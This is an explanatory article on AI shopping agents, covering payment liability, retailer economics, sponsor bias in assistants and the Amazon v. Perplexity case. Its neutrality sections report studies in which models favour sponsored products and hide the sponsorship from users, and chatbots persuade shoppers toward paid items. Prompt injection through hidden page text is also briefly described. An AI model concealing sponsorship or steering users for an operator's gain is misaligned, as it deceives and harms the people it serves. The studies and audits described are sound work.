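The hardest case is an agent that buys a lamp when the shopper only asked it to compare lamps. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. Use is unauthorized if whoever used the card lacked the cardholder's authority, but lawmakers wrote that test with people in mind. A shopper who gave an agent her card to buy things may struggle to persuade her bank that this purchase was unauthorized. Debit cards offer weaker protection, because a bank can treat a payment as authorized if the customer gave someone the means to make it and hadn't told the bank to stop allowing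 such payments.

If the bank sides with the shopper, the store usually loses the money. The store can sometimes avoid this loss if the shopper passed an extra identity check, because card networks often then make the shopper's bank cover fraud. Google's checkout uses shoppers' stored card numbers rather than the stronger of the two card authentication methods that Google Pay supports, so stores may not have this protection.

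Card companies have begun to treat agents as a separate kind of buyer. Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol help banks and stores recognize legitimate agents. In January 2026, both networks partnered with FIS, a banking technology supplier, to help banks identify and authorize purchases by agents, according to Forrester. Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026) reported that American Express warned customers in late November that agents signing in with their credentials "may no longer be able to connect."

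These measures should reduce fraud, and a signed record of the order, like the one AP2 provides, can prove what the shopper approved. But neither can show whether she would have approved the order if the agent had asked her about dimming.

Retailers that bring their own assistants into a chat take on a different risk, because they may be held responsible for what those assistants say. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after the chatbot on its website gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. If Walmart's assistant, Sparky, gives bad advice inside Gemini, Walmart will find it harder to blame Google than if Gemini had given it.

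Even a simple refund is expensive for a small store. Payment processors commonly keep their fee when a store refunds an order, so the lamp seller would lose about $3, and perhaps $10 more if it paid for the return. If the lamp cost the store $60, the combined $13 is more than a third of the $37 it would have made on the sale.

### Whether new customers are worth the loss of control

Retailers that work with AI assistants argue that a sale on another company's platform is better than no sale. "We have an opportunity to participate in a larger pie," Macy's chief executive, Tony Spring, told a Fortune conference in November. He was concerned about which tools to choose and how to avoid making shopping harder. Michael Bender of Kohl's said AI shopping was still small but attracted people who spent more than average.

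Other retailers care more about being ready. Target's chief executive, Michael Fiddelke, told analysts that it was "important for us to be at the forefront" of changes in how people buy, even though agents accounted for few of its sales. Chandhu Nair of Lowe's told Modern Retail that he wasn't looking for an immediate rise in sales. He expected Lowe's to need time to learn how to present its brand well in AI assistants.

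Whether the trade is profitable depends on how many of these buyers the store would have reached anyway. Suppose customers on the lamp seller's own site buy extras that add an average of $5 in profit per order. The store then earns $42 per lamp order there. In a chat, where it sells no extras, it earns $37 if the assistant charges no fee, or $33 after OpenAI's fee.

With these numbers, in-chat checkout benefits the store if more than about 12 percent of the people who use it are customers the store would otherwise have missed. OpenAI's fee raises that threshold to about 21 percent. Losing the extras therefore costs the store slightly more than the fee does, even though merchants could see the fee on a bill and had no record of the lost extras.

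Later purchases could change the result in either direction. A new customer who returns directly to the store may be worth several times her first order. But if an existing customer gets used to reordering through an assistant, the store loses its extras each time, and the assistant may eventually suggest a different product. In a Deloitte report that AI News cited, 81 percent of retail executives believed that generative AI would weaken customer loyalty by 2027.

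The case that assistants bring retailers new customers is stronger when they send shoppers to the store's own site. Adobe found that people who arrived this way brought in 41 percent more revenue per visit, according to TechRepublic. Many of them had probably chosen a product before they clicked, so additional visitors may not all bring in as much. The figure also comes from visits in which the store could show its other goods and see what people looked at. It gives retailers a good reason to want their products in an assistant's answers, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to let shoppers pay there.

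## Whether an assistant that sells can be neutral

Retailers want to appear in an assistant's answers, and the company that runs the assistant may earn more from some answers than from others. Google, Microsoft and Amazon already had advertising businesses in January 2026, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT early that year. The companies say they keep paid content separate from their assistants' own recommendations. That separation matters because experiments have found that many AI models favor a sponsor when their operator suggests it, and that shoppers rarely notice.

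### From a request to a few products

When a shopper asks for a good desk lamp, the assistant first gathers candidates from product feeds and catalogs, and from a web search that may turn up reviews, forum posts and manufacturers' pages. Google's catalog, the Shopping Graph, contained 50 billion listings in November 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google's shopping AI sparks surveillance pricing debate*. The AI model then picks a few products and explains its choice, and the company that runs the assistant may add advertisements.

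Shoppers see only a few of the web pages an assistant finds. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) put 117 real shopping questions to OpenAI's and Google's systems three times each. Through OpenAI's API, the connection that software developers use, a search returned 37 pages on average, and the answer cited about three. The researchers couldn't tell which pages had influenced the recommendation.

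Assistants also rely on different sources. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average only 5 percent of the websites they displayed. ChatGPT most often showed review sites such as TechRadar, while AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, favored Reddit and YouTube. A lamp with excellent magazine reviews might therefore do well in ChatGPT but not appear in AI Overviews. Business deals can also affect the sources. OpenAI and Google both have agreements that give them live access to Reddit's data.

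A short list gives whoever compiles it more power over sales than a long one. If a lamp falls from third to fourth on a page of 50, some shoppers will still find it. If an assistant shows only three lamps, the shopper won't see the fourth unless she suspects that the first three weren't enough and asks for more.

The wording of recommendations adds to this power. ChatGPT used phrases of personal preference, such as "my pick," in 79 percent of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7 percent for Gemini and 2 percent for AI Overviews.

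However, the short list can change when a question is repeated. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a question to ChatGPT, about 18 percent of all the products it named appeared in both answers. Two lists of three products with one in common would overlap about as much. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. This variation gives more stores a chance to appear, but it also makes favoritism harder to detect, since a store may be missing from an answer by chance.

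### Three ways to earn money from recommendations

An assistant's owner can charge a fee on each sale, sell advertising or charge users a subscription. The sales fee gives the owner the most direct reason to favor one product over another.

Suppose two stores sell equally good lamps for $100. Store A pays the assistant's owner 2 percent of each sale, and Store B pays 6 percent. If 1,000 shoppers buy a lamp and split evenly between the stores, the owner earns $4,000. If the assistant puts Store B's lamp first and 800 of those shoppers choose it, the owner earns $5,200.

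At first the shoppers lose nothing, because the lamps are equally good and cost the same. Store A loses 300 sales, worth $30,000. If it raises the fee it pays to 6 percent to win them back, both stores will pay $6 per lamp and will probably try to recover some of that through higher prices. Shoppers would then pay more for lamps that are no better, because the stores competed over rankings.

The assistant could come to favor Store B without anyone telling it to, if its owner tests two ranking systems and keeps the one that earns more.

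Charging every store the same percentage would remove the reason to prefer Store B, but the company running the assistant would still have a reason to favor expensive purchases. A 4 percent fee brings in $8 on a $200 lamp, $4 on a $100 lamp, and nothing if the assistant advises the shopper to keep her old one. In practice, OpenAI charged Shopify merchants 4 percent and Etsy sellers nothing, so it could earn more by recommending a vase from a Shopify store than the same vase on Etsy, unless Etsy itself was paying.

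Advertising can earn money for an assistant's owner even when nobody buys. It favors sellers with large budgets and gives the owner a reason to turn conversations toward shopping. It may also discourage clear advice. In a post that PPC Land quoted, Steven Liss, who said he had run millions of ads in AI search, argued that recommending one brand while advertising its direct competitor was a contradiction. An owner that wants to sell the competitor an ad therefore has some reason to make the recommendation less definite.

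A company that funds its assistant through subscriptions has the least reason to favor any seller, because its income depends on users finding the assistant worth paying for. Anthropic, which takes this approach with Claude, promises no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers and no unrequested product placements, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). But subscriptions don't bring in enough money for every assistant. Most of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users weren't paying in March, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch*. A subscription can also create bias. Amazon, for example, has a reason to steer Prime members to goods that qualify for Prime delivery.

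### What the companies promise

When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, it said that sellers' fees didn't influence product results and that ChatGPT didn't prefer items with the feature. But it also said that when several merchants sold the same product, Instant Checkout was one of the factors in ranking them, along with price, availability and quality. A store that paid the fee could therefore gain an advantage over another store selling the same product. OpenAI said the aim was to improve the shopper's experience, which is plausible because paying in the chat might be easier, but the preference also earned OpenAI money.

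OpenAI's rule is that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Ads may appear below answers for users of the free version or the cheaper Go subscription, and advertisers can pay per view or per click. The pilot reportedly reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026, *Just Ask for a Table*). In August, OpenAI expanded advertising to 31 European markets. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a finding that ads are most likely to appear when people ask for product recommendations, in 10 to 14 percent of sessions.

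Google earns money from advertisers and doesn't charge stores a fee on purchases in its assistants. It shows ads from advertisers' existing campaigns in AI Overviews by default. In January it was also testing ads in AI Mode, and it introduced Direct Offers, which shows a special discount to people who seem ready to buy. The advertiser sets up the offer and Google uses AI to decide when to show it, according to eCommerceNews Asia's *Google unveils AI shopping protocol & brand agents* (2026). The first participants included Petco, e.l.f. Cosmetics and the luggage maker Samsonite. Google planned to add bundles and free shipping.

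A shopper comparing suitcases in AI Mode might therefore get a Samsonite discount just before she decides. The discount may save her money, but it may also change her decision, and she can't see which other brands would have offered one if they had been in the program. Once Google adds checkout to these offers, as it planned in May, the ad and the purchase will appear together.

Microsoft draws Copilot's ads from its existing advertising campaigns, and advertisers can't bid for space in Copilot alone. Its January promises to retailers don't cover how Copilot ranks their products.

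Perplexity lets users buy products through its service, but its help page says advertisers can't pay to appear among related products.

Amazon has the most income to protect from advertising in its own store. Brands pay for sponsored places in its search results, and its advertising revenue, which also includes video and other ads, was about $69 billion in 2025. Perplexity has argued that Amazon keeps outside agents away to protect this income. *The Checkout Wars* made a similar argument about online retail in general, on the grounds that agents "do not see banner ads" and don't browse related products. But one of the experiments below found that sponsored listings can still affect an agent's choice.

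### The dispute over "upselling"

On the day Google announced UCP, Lindsay Owens, who runs the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative, wrote on X that the plan included "personalized upselling." She described this as "analyzing your chat data and using it to overcharge you." Senator Elizabeth Warren shared Owens's posts and accused Google of helping retailers trick people into spending more.

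Owens was referring to an item on UCP's roadmap, a future function for "personalized recommendations and upsells based on user context." Google replied within two days that upselling means showing people more expensive products they might like, not overcharging them. It said merchants couldn't show higher prices on Google than on their own sites, and that Direct Offers "cannot be used to raise prices," according to Search Engine Journal's *Google: AI Mode Checkout Can't Raise Prices*.

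Upselling differs from personalized pricing. A store upsells when it suggests a $150 lamp to someone looking at a $100 lamp. It personalizes prices when it charges two people different amounts for the same lamp because of what it knows about them. The roadmap supports Owens's claim about upselling but doesn't mention personalized prices. Her wider concern was what the system might eventually do. She wrote that combining search history, AI chats and retailers' data "could create the ultimate surveillance pricing squeeze."

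Google's price rule doesn't prevent that. A store could list a lamp at $110 on both Google and its own site, then use Direct Offers to offer it to selected shoppers for $95. Nobody would pay more than the price on the store's site, but two people could pay different prices, and what they had told the assistant might affect who got the discount. There is no evidence that stores have raised their list prices for this purpose. Google also said that Business Agent, a tool that lets shoppers chat with a brand in Google Search, can't change a retailer's prices based on an individual's data, according to Storyboard18's *Google's AI shopping push sparks consumer backlash over fears of 'surveillance pricing'* (2026).

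On February 3, Warren (2026) sent Sundar Pichai a letter with 12 questions. She asked what data Google and retailers would exchange, whether either would show personalized prices, and what internal audits Google would run. She also warned that retailers' agents might learn to keep prices high without an explicit agreement, though she gave no example of this happening through UCP.

In the letter, Warren claims that Google "admitted" it would use sensitive data, such as health or financial information, to sell people more expensive products. This overstates her source, a reply on X in which Google defended showing premium options but didn't say it would use sensitive data to choose them. She makes a stronger point when she asks how users would know when Gemini suggested a product because of "upselling objectives, advertising incentives, or sensitive user data." Google's rule against higher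 prices doesn't resolve this, because an assistant can recommend a more expensive product without changing its price.

The Sling, a competition policy publication, also considered upselling the lesser concern because the practice happens everywhere. It linked the criticism of UCP to court rulings that Google had acted anticompetitively in search and display advertising.

### How agents choose without a sponsor's instructions

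An assistant can treat sellers unequally even if its owner has no financial interest in the result. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store and had agents running Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose one of eight products on a page. They tested eight kinds of goods, including lamps, toothpaste and washing machines, and generated 500 versions of the page for each kind, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. This let them separate the effect of a label from the quality of the product that carried it.

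The table shows their estimates for a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents were more likely to choose a product the store endorsed and slightly less likely to choose one labeled "Sponsored." But a sponsored product usually gets a better position as well as a label, and all three models chose products in the top row more often. Together, the estimated effects of the label and a move from the bottom row to the top would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10 percent to roughly 25 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, 20 percent with GPT-4.1 and 11 percent with Gemini. A store whose customers shop through agents could therefore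 still sell prominent positions, though the value of those positions would depend on which agents the customers used.

Agents still showed position bias when they were told to ignore position, and when they were given a plain list of product data instead of a web page. Such a list is closer to what an agent receives through a commerce protocol. UCP and ACP can give agents accurate prices, but they don't make agents use those prices sensibly. When otherwise identical products differed only slightly in price, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest about 9 percent of the time.

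Sellers can also write product descriptions to appeal to AI agents. Allouah and colleagues asked an AI model to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but about a quarter produced significant gains. One raised a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's choices by almost 22 percentage points.

Agents that negotiate with sellers can also favor a fast reply over a better offer. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft and Arizona State University simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers exchanged messages with agents for up to 300 restaurants and ordered meals. All the models tested, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, tended to accept the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a restaurant 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering something better.

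The researchers measured each customer's benefit as

$$U = V \times F - P,$$

where *V* is the value of the meal to the customer, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. They set *V* at twice the average price of the requested items. If those items cost $11 on average, a suitable meal at that price gives the customer a benefit of $11. If the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating she asked for, she loses $11. Accepting a fast but unsuitable offer is therefore costly.

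When the agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, however many were listed. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more. Still, a short list can help an agent if the search that produced it was good, which gives whoever controls that search even more influence.

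### What happens when the operator favors a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a direct conflict between the interests of the user and those of the assistant's operator. The study had 23 AI models recommend flights for a travel company. Hidden instructions encouraged the models, but didn't require them, to favor airlines that paid the company a commission. Each user could take a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

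Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended it to 64 percent of users who appeared wealthy and 49 percent of those who appeared poor.

The researchers also told the models how much commission the company would earn (1, 10 or 20 percent) and how much money the user had. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but less consistently to the commission. This suggests that a model in the lamp example might favor any store its operator called a partner, however much commission that store paid. The operator could still consider commissions when choosing which stores to call partners.

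In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Models often suggested a sponsored flight anyway, and on average hid the sponsorship in 65 percent of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5, which was among the least likely to recommend the expensive flight in the first test, hid the sponsorship almost every time it mentioned a sponsored flight. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so a check for factual errors would have missed the hidden sponsorship.

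Better instructions helped many models, but not all. Even when told to consider only the customer's interests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time.

Shoppers may be able to protect themselves by first asking the assistant for a neutral comparison table. Maier and colleagues repeated the flight test with ten models whose weights anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. The ten recommended the sponsored flight 47 percent of the time on average, but only 1 percent of the time when the user asked for the table first. For the OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53 percent to zero. The table puts the two prices side by side, which makes the expensive flight hard to justify. It would help less with the two $100 lamps, where the only difference is a fee the shopper can't see.

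These experiments show what models do when an operator asks them to favor sponsors. They aren't evidence that OpenAI, Google or Microsoft gives its assistant such instructions, and OpenAI's stated rules forbid advertisers from influencing ChatGPT's answers.

Larger and newer models aren't consistently more neutral. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, larger Claude and Gemini models favored users more than smaller ones did, but the opposite was true for Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama. In the later tests by Maier and colleagues, two Qwen models released in 2026 recommended the sponsored flight 81 and 73 percent of the time. A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. GPT-4o's rate in the later tests was 45 percent, compared with about 71 percent implied by the original study, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row of a store page to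 the top. The companies have since released newer models, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to what their assistants do now.

### Whether shoppers notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested people instead of simulated customers. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalog, using either a search page or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. They randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored," so about 20 percent of people would have picked one by chance.

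Afterward, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favored any books, and which ones. The detection score in the table is the share of each participant's guesses that were right, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
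| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect, but when the assistant promoted them in conversation, their share was nearly triple that in search. This supports OpenAI's decision to keep ads out of the answer. It also suggests that labels offer little protection if a company lets the assistant argue for a sponsor, since labeling made no statistically significant difference (61.2 versus 55.5 percent).

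It is less clear how much the persuasion hurt people. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot persuaded were no more likely to do so than the others. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cautions that none of the studies of AI models' product choices directly measures how well off the buyer ends up. A buyer who pays twice as much for a similar flight is plainly worse off, but a reader may enjoy a sponsored novel as much as the one she would have chosen herself.

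### What disclosure and audits could reveal

A shopper who sees a "Sponsored" label knows that a seller paid for placement, but she can't tell from the label whether the assistant's owner also earns fees on unlabeled products or whether those fees affected their ranking. To judge that, she would need to know what each seller pays and whether the ranking system uses that information. A rule that fees don't affect rankings is only useful if someone outside the company can check that it is followed.

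Another form of disclosure would separate the adviser from the salesperson. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general assistant should keep showing alternatives, even if merchants consider this weak selling. Brands would use a separate, openly commercial agent. Google's Business Agent and Microsoft's Brand Agents come close to this, since a shopper who talks to Reebok's agent knows it is there to sell Reebok's shoes. The separation would fail if the general assistant sent shoppers to Reebok because Reebok had paid.

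Audits could test the assistant's behavior directly. In the lamp example, an auditor could ask for a lamp many times, swap the two stores' fees, and ask again. If the assistant favored Store B when B had the higher fee and Store A after the swap, the fee would be the likely cause. The auditor would need the company's help, because outsiders don't know the fees and can't change them. *TourMart* (2026) presents a tool for auditing whether AI travel agents steer customers toward higher commissions.

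Such a test would need many requests because answers vary so much. If each of the two lamps should come first half the time, an auditor would need about 800 requests to have a good chance of detecting that one came first 55 percent of the time. That small advantage could be worth a lot to a store if millions of people asked.

The auditor would also have to test the version that shoppers use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same questions to ChatGPT's website and to OpenAI's API at almost the same time, and on average only 12 percent of the websites displayed were the same. An API test could therefore miss a bias on ChatGPT's website or find one that shoppers never encounter.

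Even careful researchers can mismeasure an assistant's bias. Maier and colleagues used a second AI model to judge whether each answer recommended the sponsored flight. In their first attempt, some judges didn't have enough room to finish their responses, and the assistant appeared to recommend the sponsored flight 4.7 percent of the time. The original study implied a rate of about 65 percent for a comparable model. An auditor who made the same mistake and published only the final percentage could have reported that a heavily biased assistant was neutral.

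The European Union has the clearest legal route to such checks. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, which also covers Google's search services. OpenAI must therefore assess risks to consumers, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. If auditors can obtain the fees and ranking rules, they could test whether payments change recommendations. If they have only the assistant's answers, they could show that it favors a store, but not whether the store paid for that.

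## Whether a shopper's agent may enter a store that does not want it

A store that doesn't want to sell through an AI assistant can decline to connect its checkout to one, but that won't keep out a browser agent, which uses the store's ordinary web pages. Amazon sued Perplexity over such an agent in November 2025, and by the fall of 2026 Amazon was in a similar dispute with Meta.

Perplexity maintains that an agent is the shopper's tool and may enter any store the shopper may. Meta in effect took the same position when it declined Amazon's request to exclude Amazon's store from Meta's agent, Muse. Amazon maintains that a store may decide which software to admit, and that it must know when an agent is acting in order to decide. In August 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Perplexity on whether its agent had probably broken computer-fraud law, but left most of the larger dispute open.

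### How a browser agent buys something

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy dental chews for her puppy from a pet shop's website. The agent goes through these steps:

1. It reads the page, either from a screenshot or from the page's code.
2. It plans what to do next, such as typing "puppy dental chews" into the search box.
3. It does that, reads the page that follows, and repeats the process until the chews are in the cart.
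4. It fills in the address and delivery forms.
5. It shows the shopper the order and asks her to confirm it.
6. It pays.

Buying through a store's web pages is clumsier for an agent than using a commerce protocol. The agent has to work out the price and pack size from a page designed for people, and a new pop-up window can confuse it.

Perplexity's Assistant is an optional agent in Comet, a web browser that runs on the shopper's own computer. It takes screenshots of what the browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched on September 8, 2026, runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). People give it tasks in its own app or in WhatsApp.

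A browser agent can pay with a card the shopper has saved at the store, with a card of its own, or through a digital wallet. Comet's Assistant could buy things from inside a shopper's Amazon account. According to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* (2026), Muse has its own payment card and asks before spending money. OpenAI's Dots pay through ChatGPT Wallet. Instinct, from a startup of the same name, and Elon Musk's Grok also shop for people.

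*Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, a security company that verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over 45 days after the release of agents such as Instinct and Muse. The rise started from a very low base, and Cheq has a commercial interest in stores worrying about agents. Still, stores that could ignore agents in the summer had more reason to decide before the holidays whether to admit them.

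### The case for the shopper's agent

Perplexity argues that a shopper who is allowed to buy something can also choose software to help her buy it. "Your user agent works for you, not for Perplexity, and certainly not for Amazon," the company wrote in a statement quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025). It said corporations had no right to discriminate against people based on the AI they chose to represent them.

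Shoppers already use a lot of software that stores didn't choose. The American Civil Liberties Union, which filed a brief in the case with two other groups, gave examples in *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle*: browser extensions that block ads or track prices, tools that translate web pages, and screen readers for people with low vision. Some of these cost websites money. The ACLU argued that if a store could make a customer's software illegal by objecting to it, the store could also make an ad blocker illegal.

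Perplexity also questions Amazon's motives. It told the court that "AI agents don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's advertising and can't be upsold, according to Courthouse News.

The comparison with a screen reader is limited because a shopping agent may choose between two brands of dental chews, which a screen reader doesn't do. Perplexity's servers also receive pictures of the pages the agent visits, which can include pages inside the shopper's account. Whether such an agent works only for the shopper depends on how the company that owns it makes money, which the shopper can't easily check.

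### The case for the store

Amazon's first argument is that businesses acting for customers normally identify themselves, and that Perplexity wanted an exception. Its November 2025 statement, quoted in TechCrunch's *Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing*, compared shopping agents with food delivery apps, which identify themselves to restaurants, and travel agencies, which identify themselves to airlines.

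AI agents also raise a security concern because they are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or product review and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. If an agent with access to a customer's Amazon account followed such an instruction, the customer would probably expect Amazon to fix the problem. A store that knows it is dealing with an agent can ask for extra confirmation before a large order.

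Amazon also has obligations to advertisers. According to its complaint, quoted by RetailWire, advertisers pay only for "legitimate human impressions," so Amazon had to build new ways to detect automated traffic and exclude it from the count. Brands shouldn't have to pay when an agent loads a page of sponsored dog treats that nobody sees. This is a better argument for requiring agents to identify themselves than for banning them, because Amazon could then leave their visits out of the bill.

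Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). An agent that followed both rules could look at dental chews but couldn't buy them, because ordering requires an account. Under these terms, Perplexity would need Amazon's permission to shop there even if it identified its agent. TechCrunch suggested that identification would be enough, if Amazon is to be believed.

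Amazon's treatment of small shops in Buy for Me weakens its standing to complain, but doesn't settle whether agents may enter other retailers' stores against their wishes. Practical Ecommerce's *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents* found that eBay was also moving to stop independent agents from completing purchases. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon. The National Retail Federation and the US airlines' trade association also filed briefs in the appeal.

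### From the complaint to the injunction

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products couldn't use the Amazon store. Amazon raised the matter twice with Perplexity's chief executive in September 2025 and sent a formal demand to stop on October 31, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit vacates Amazon injunction; AI agent logs emerge as eDiscovery issue*. Perplexity responded with a blog post titled "Bullying Is Not Innovation." Amazon sued on November 4 in the federal court for the Northern District of California.

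The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law that Congress passed in the 1980s against hacking, and on a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). To win under the part of the CFAA that Amazon used, a company has to prove five things about the defendant:

- It intentionally accessed a computer.
- It did so without authorization, or went beyond the authorization it had.
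- It obtained information by doing so.
- The computer was a "protected" one, which includes any computer used in interstate commerce.
- The conduct caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Amazon's servers qualify as protected computers. In the trial court, the parties argued mostly about authorization. Shoppers had given the Assistant permission to use their accounts, but Amazon had refused permission.

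On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected.

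Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures ran a website that used people's Facebook accounts with their permission, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that the users' permission wasn't enough. It gave the example of a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can ban him even though his friend lent him the key. Amazon's case fit that precedent well because Amazon had also sent a letter withdrawing permission.

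The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned that Chesney's approach would reach far beyond shopping. Researchers sometimes create accounts with different races or genders to test whether a website shows people different housing offers. EFF argued that a company that disliked this research could make it a crime just by sending a letter.

Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit paused the injunction, according to *9th Circ. Pauses Ban On Perplexity Bot's Amazon Shopping* (Weld, March 17, 2026). Stays kept the injunction from ever taking effect, and *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an order that "would have" barred the agent. At the hearing in June, one of the appeal judges worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction, according to *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With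 Perplexity AI* (Riley, 2026).

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

On August 4, 2026, the three appeal judges unanimously threw out the injunction. Judge Milan D. Smith Jr., who wrote the opinion in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, concentrated on the first item in the list above, whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. If it hadn't, it didn't matter whether Amazon had given permission.

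The Supreme Court had defined "access" in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) as entering a computer system or part of one. Smith first found that Perplexity's own computers did not enter Amazon's system, because only the browser on the shopper's computer exchanges data with Amazon. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the browser loads a page, the Assistant sends information about it to Perplexity, and Perplexity returns an instruction that the Assistant carries out on the page.

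Amazon also argued that Perplexity was using the Assistant to access Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers directed every step even if they never contacted Amazon's. The court rejected this too. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

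Calling the Assistant a tool is the least secure step in the reasoning, because it doesn't settle whose tool it is. The shopper sets the task, such as buying dental chews, but Perplexity's servers determine which pages the Assistant opens and which buttons it clicks. The court answered that receiving screenshots and sending instructions don't "by themselves" amount to entering Amazon's servers. It also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal law in favor of the accused. The rule applied even though Amazon sought only an injunction, because the same words in the CFAA define both a crime and a ground for a civil suit.

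The judges were also concerned that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, a customer who sent the Assistant to her own account might be guilty of helping it. They thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that.

The court distinguished two earlier cases. *Power Ventures* had mostly concerned authorization, and the judges had assumed without much analysis that the company accessed Facebook's servers. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a browser extension had only collected data that Facebook had already sent to its users' computers. The Assistant did more than that extension, but neither company's servers had direct contact with the website's.

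The California claim would probably fail as well. The state's law defines access more broadly and also covers "causing" a computer to be accessed, but the court held that the user, rather than the company sending navigation instructions, accessed Amazon or caused the access.

#### Harm and the public interest

To get a preliminary injunction, a company must also show that it is likely to suffer harm that money can't repair, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order would serve the public interest. The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's case weak on all three, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026).

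Amazon argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product, which would make shopping at Amazon worse. The court considered this too abstract, and thought customers would blame the Assistant because they had chosen to use it. That is debatable, since shoppers often complain to the store that charged their card. Amazon's evidence on security was also limited, because its expert couldn't fully reproduce the risks the company described.

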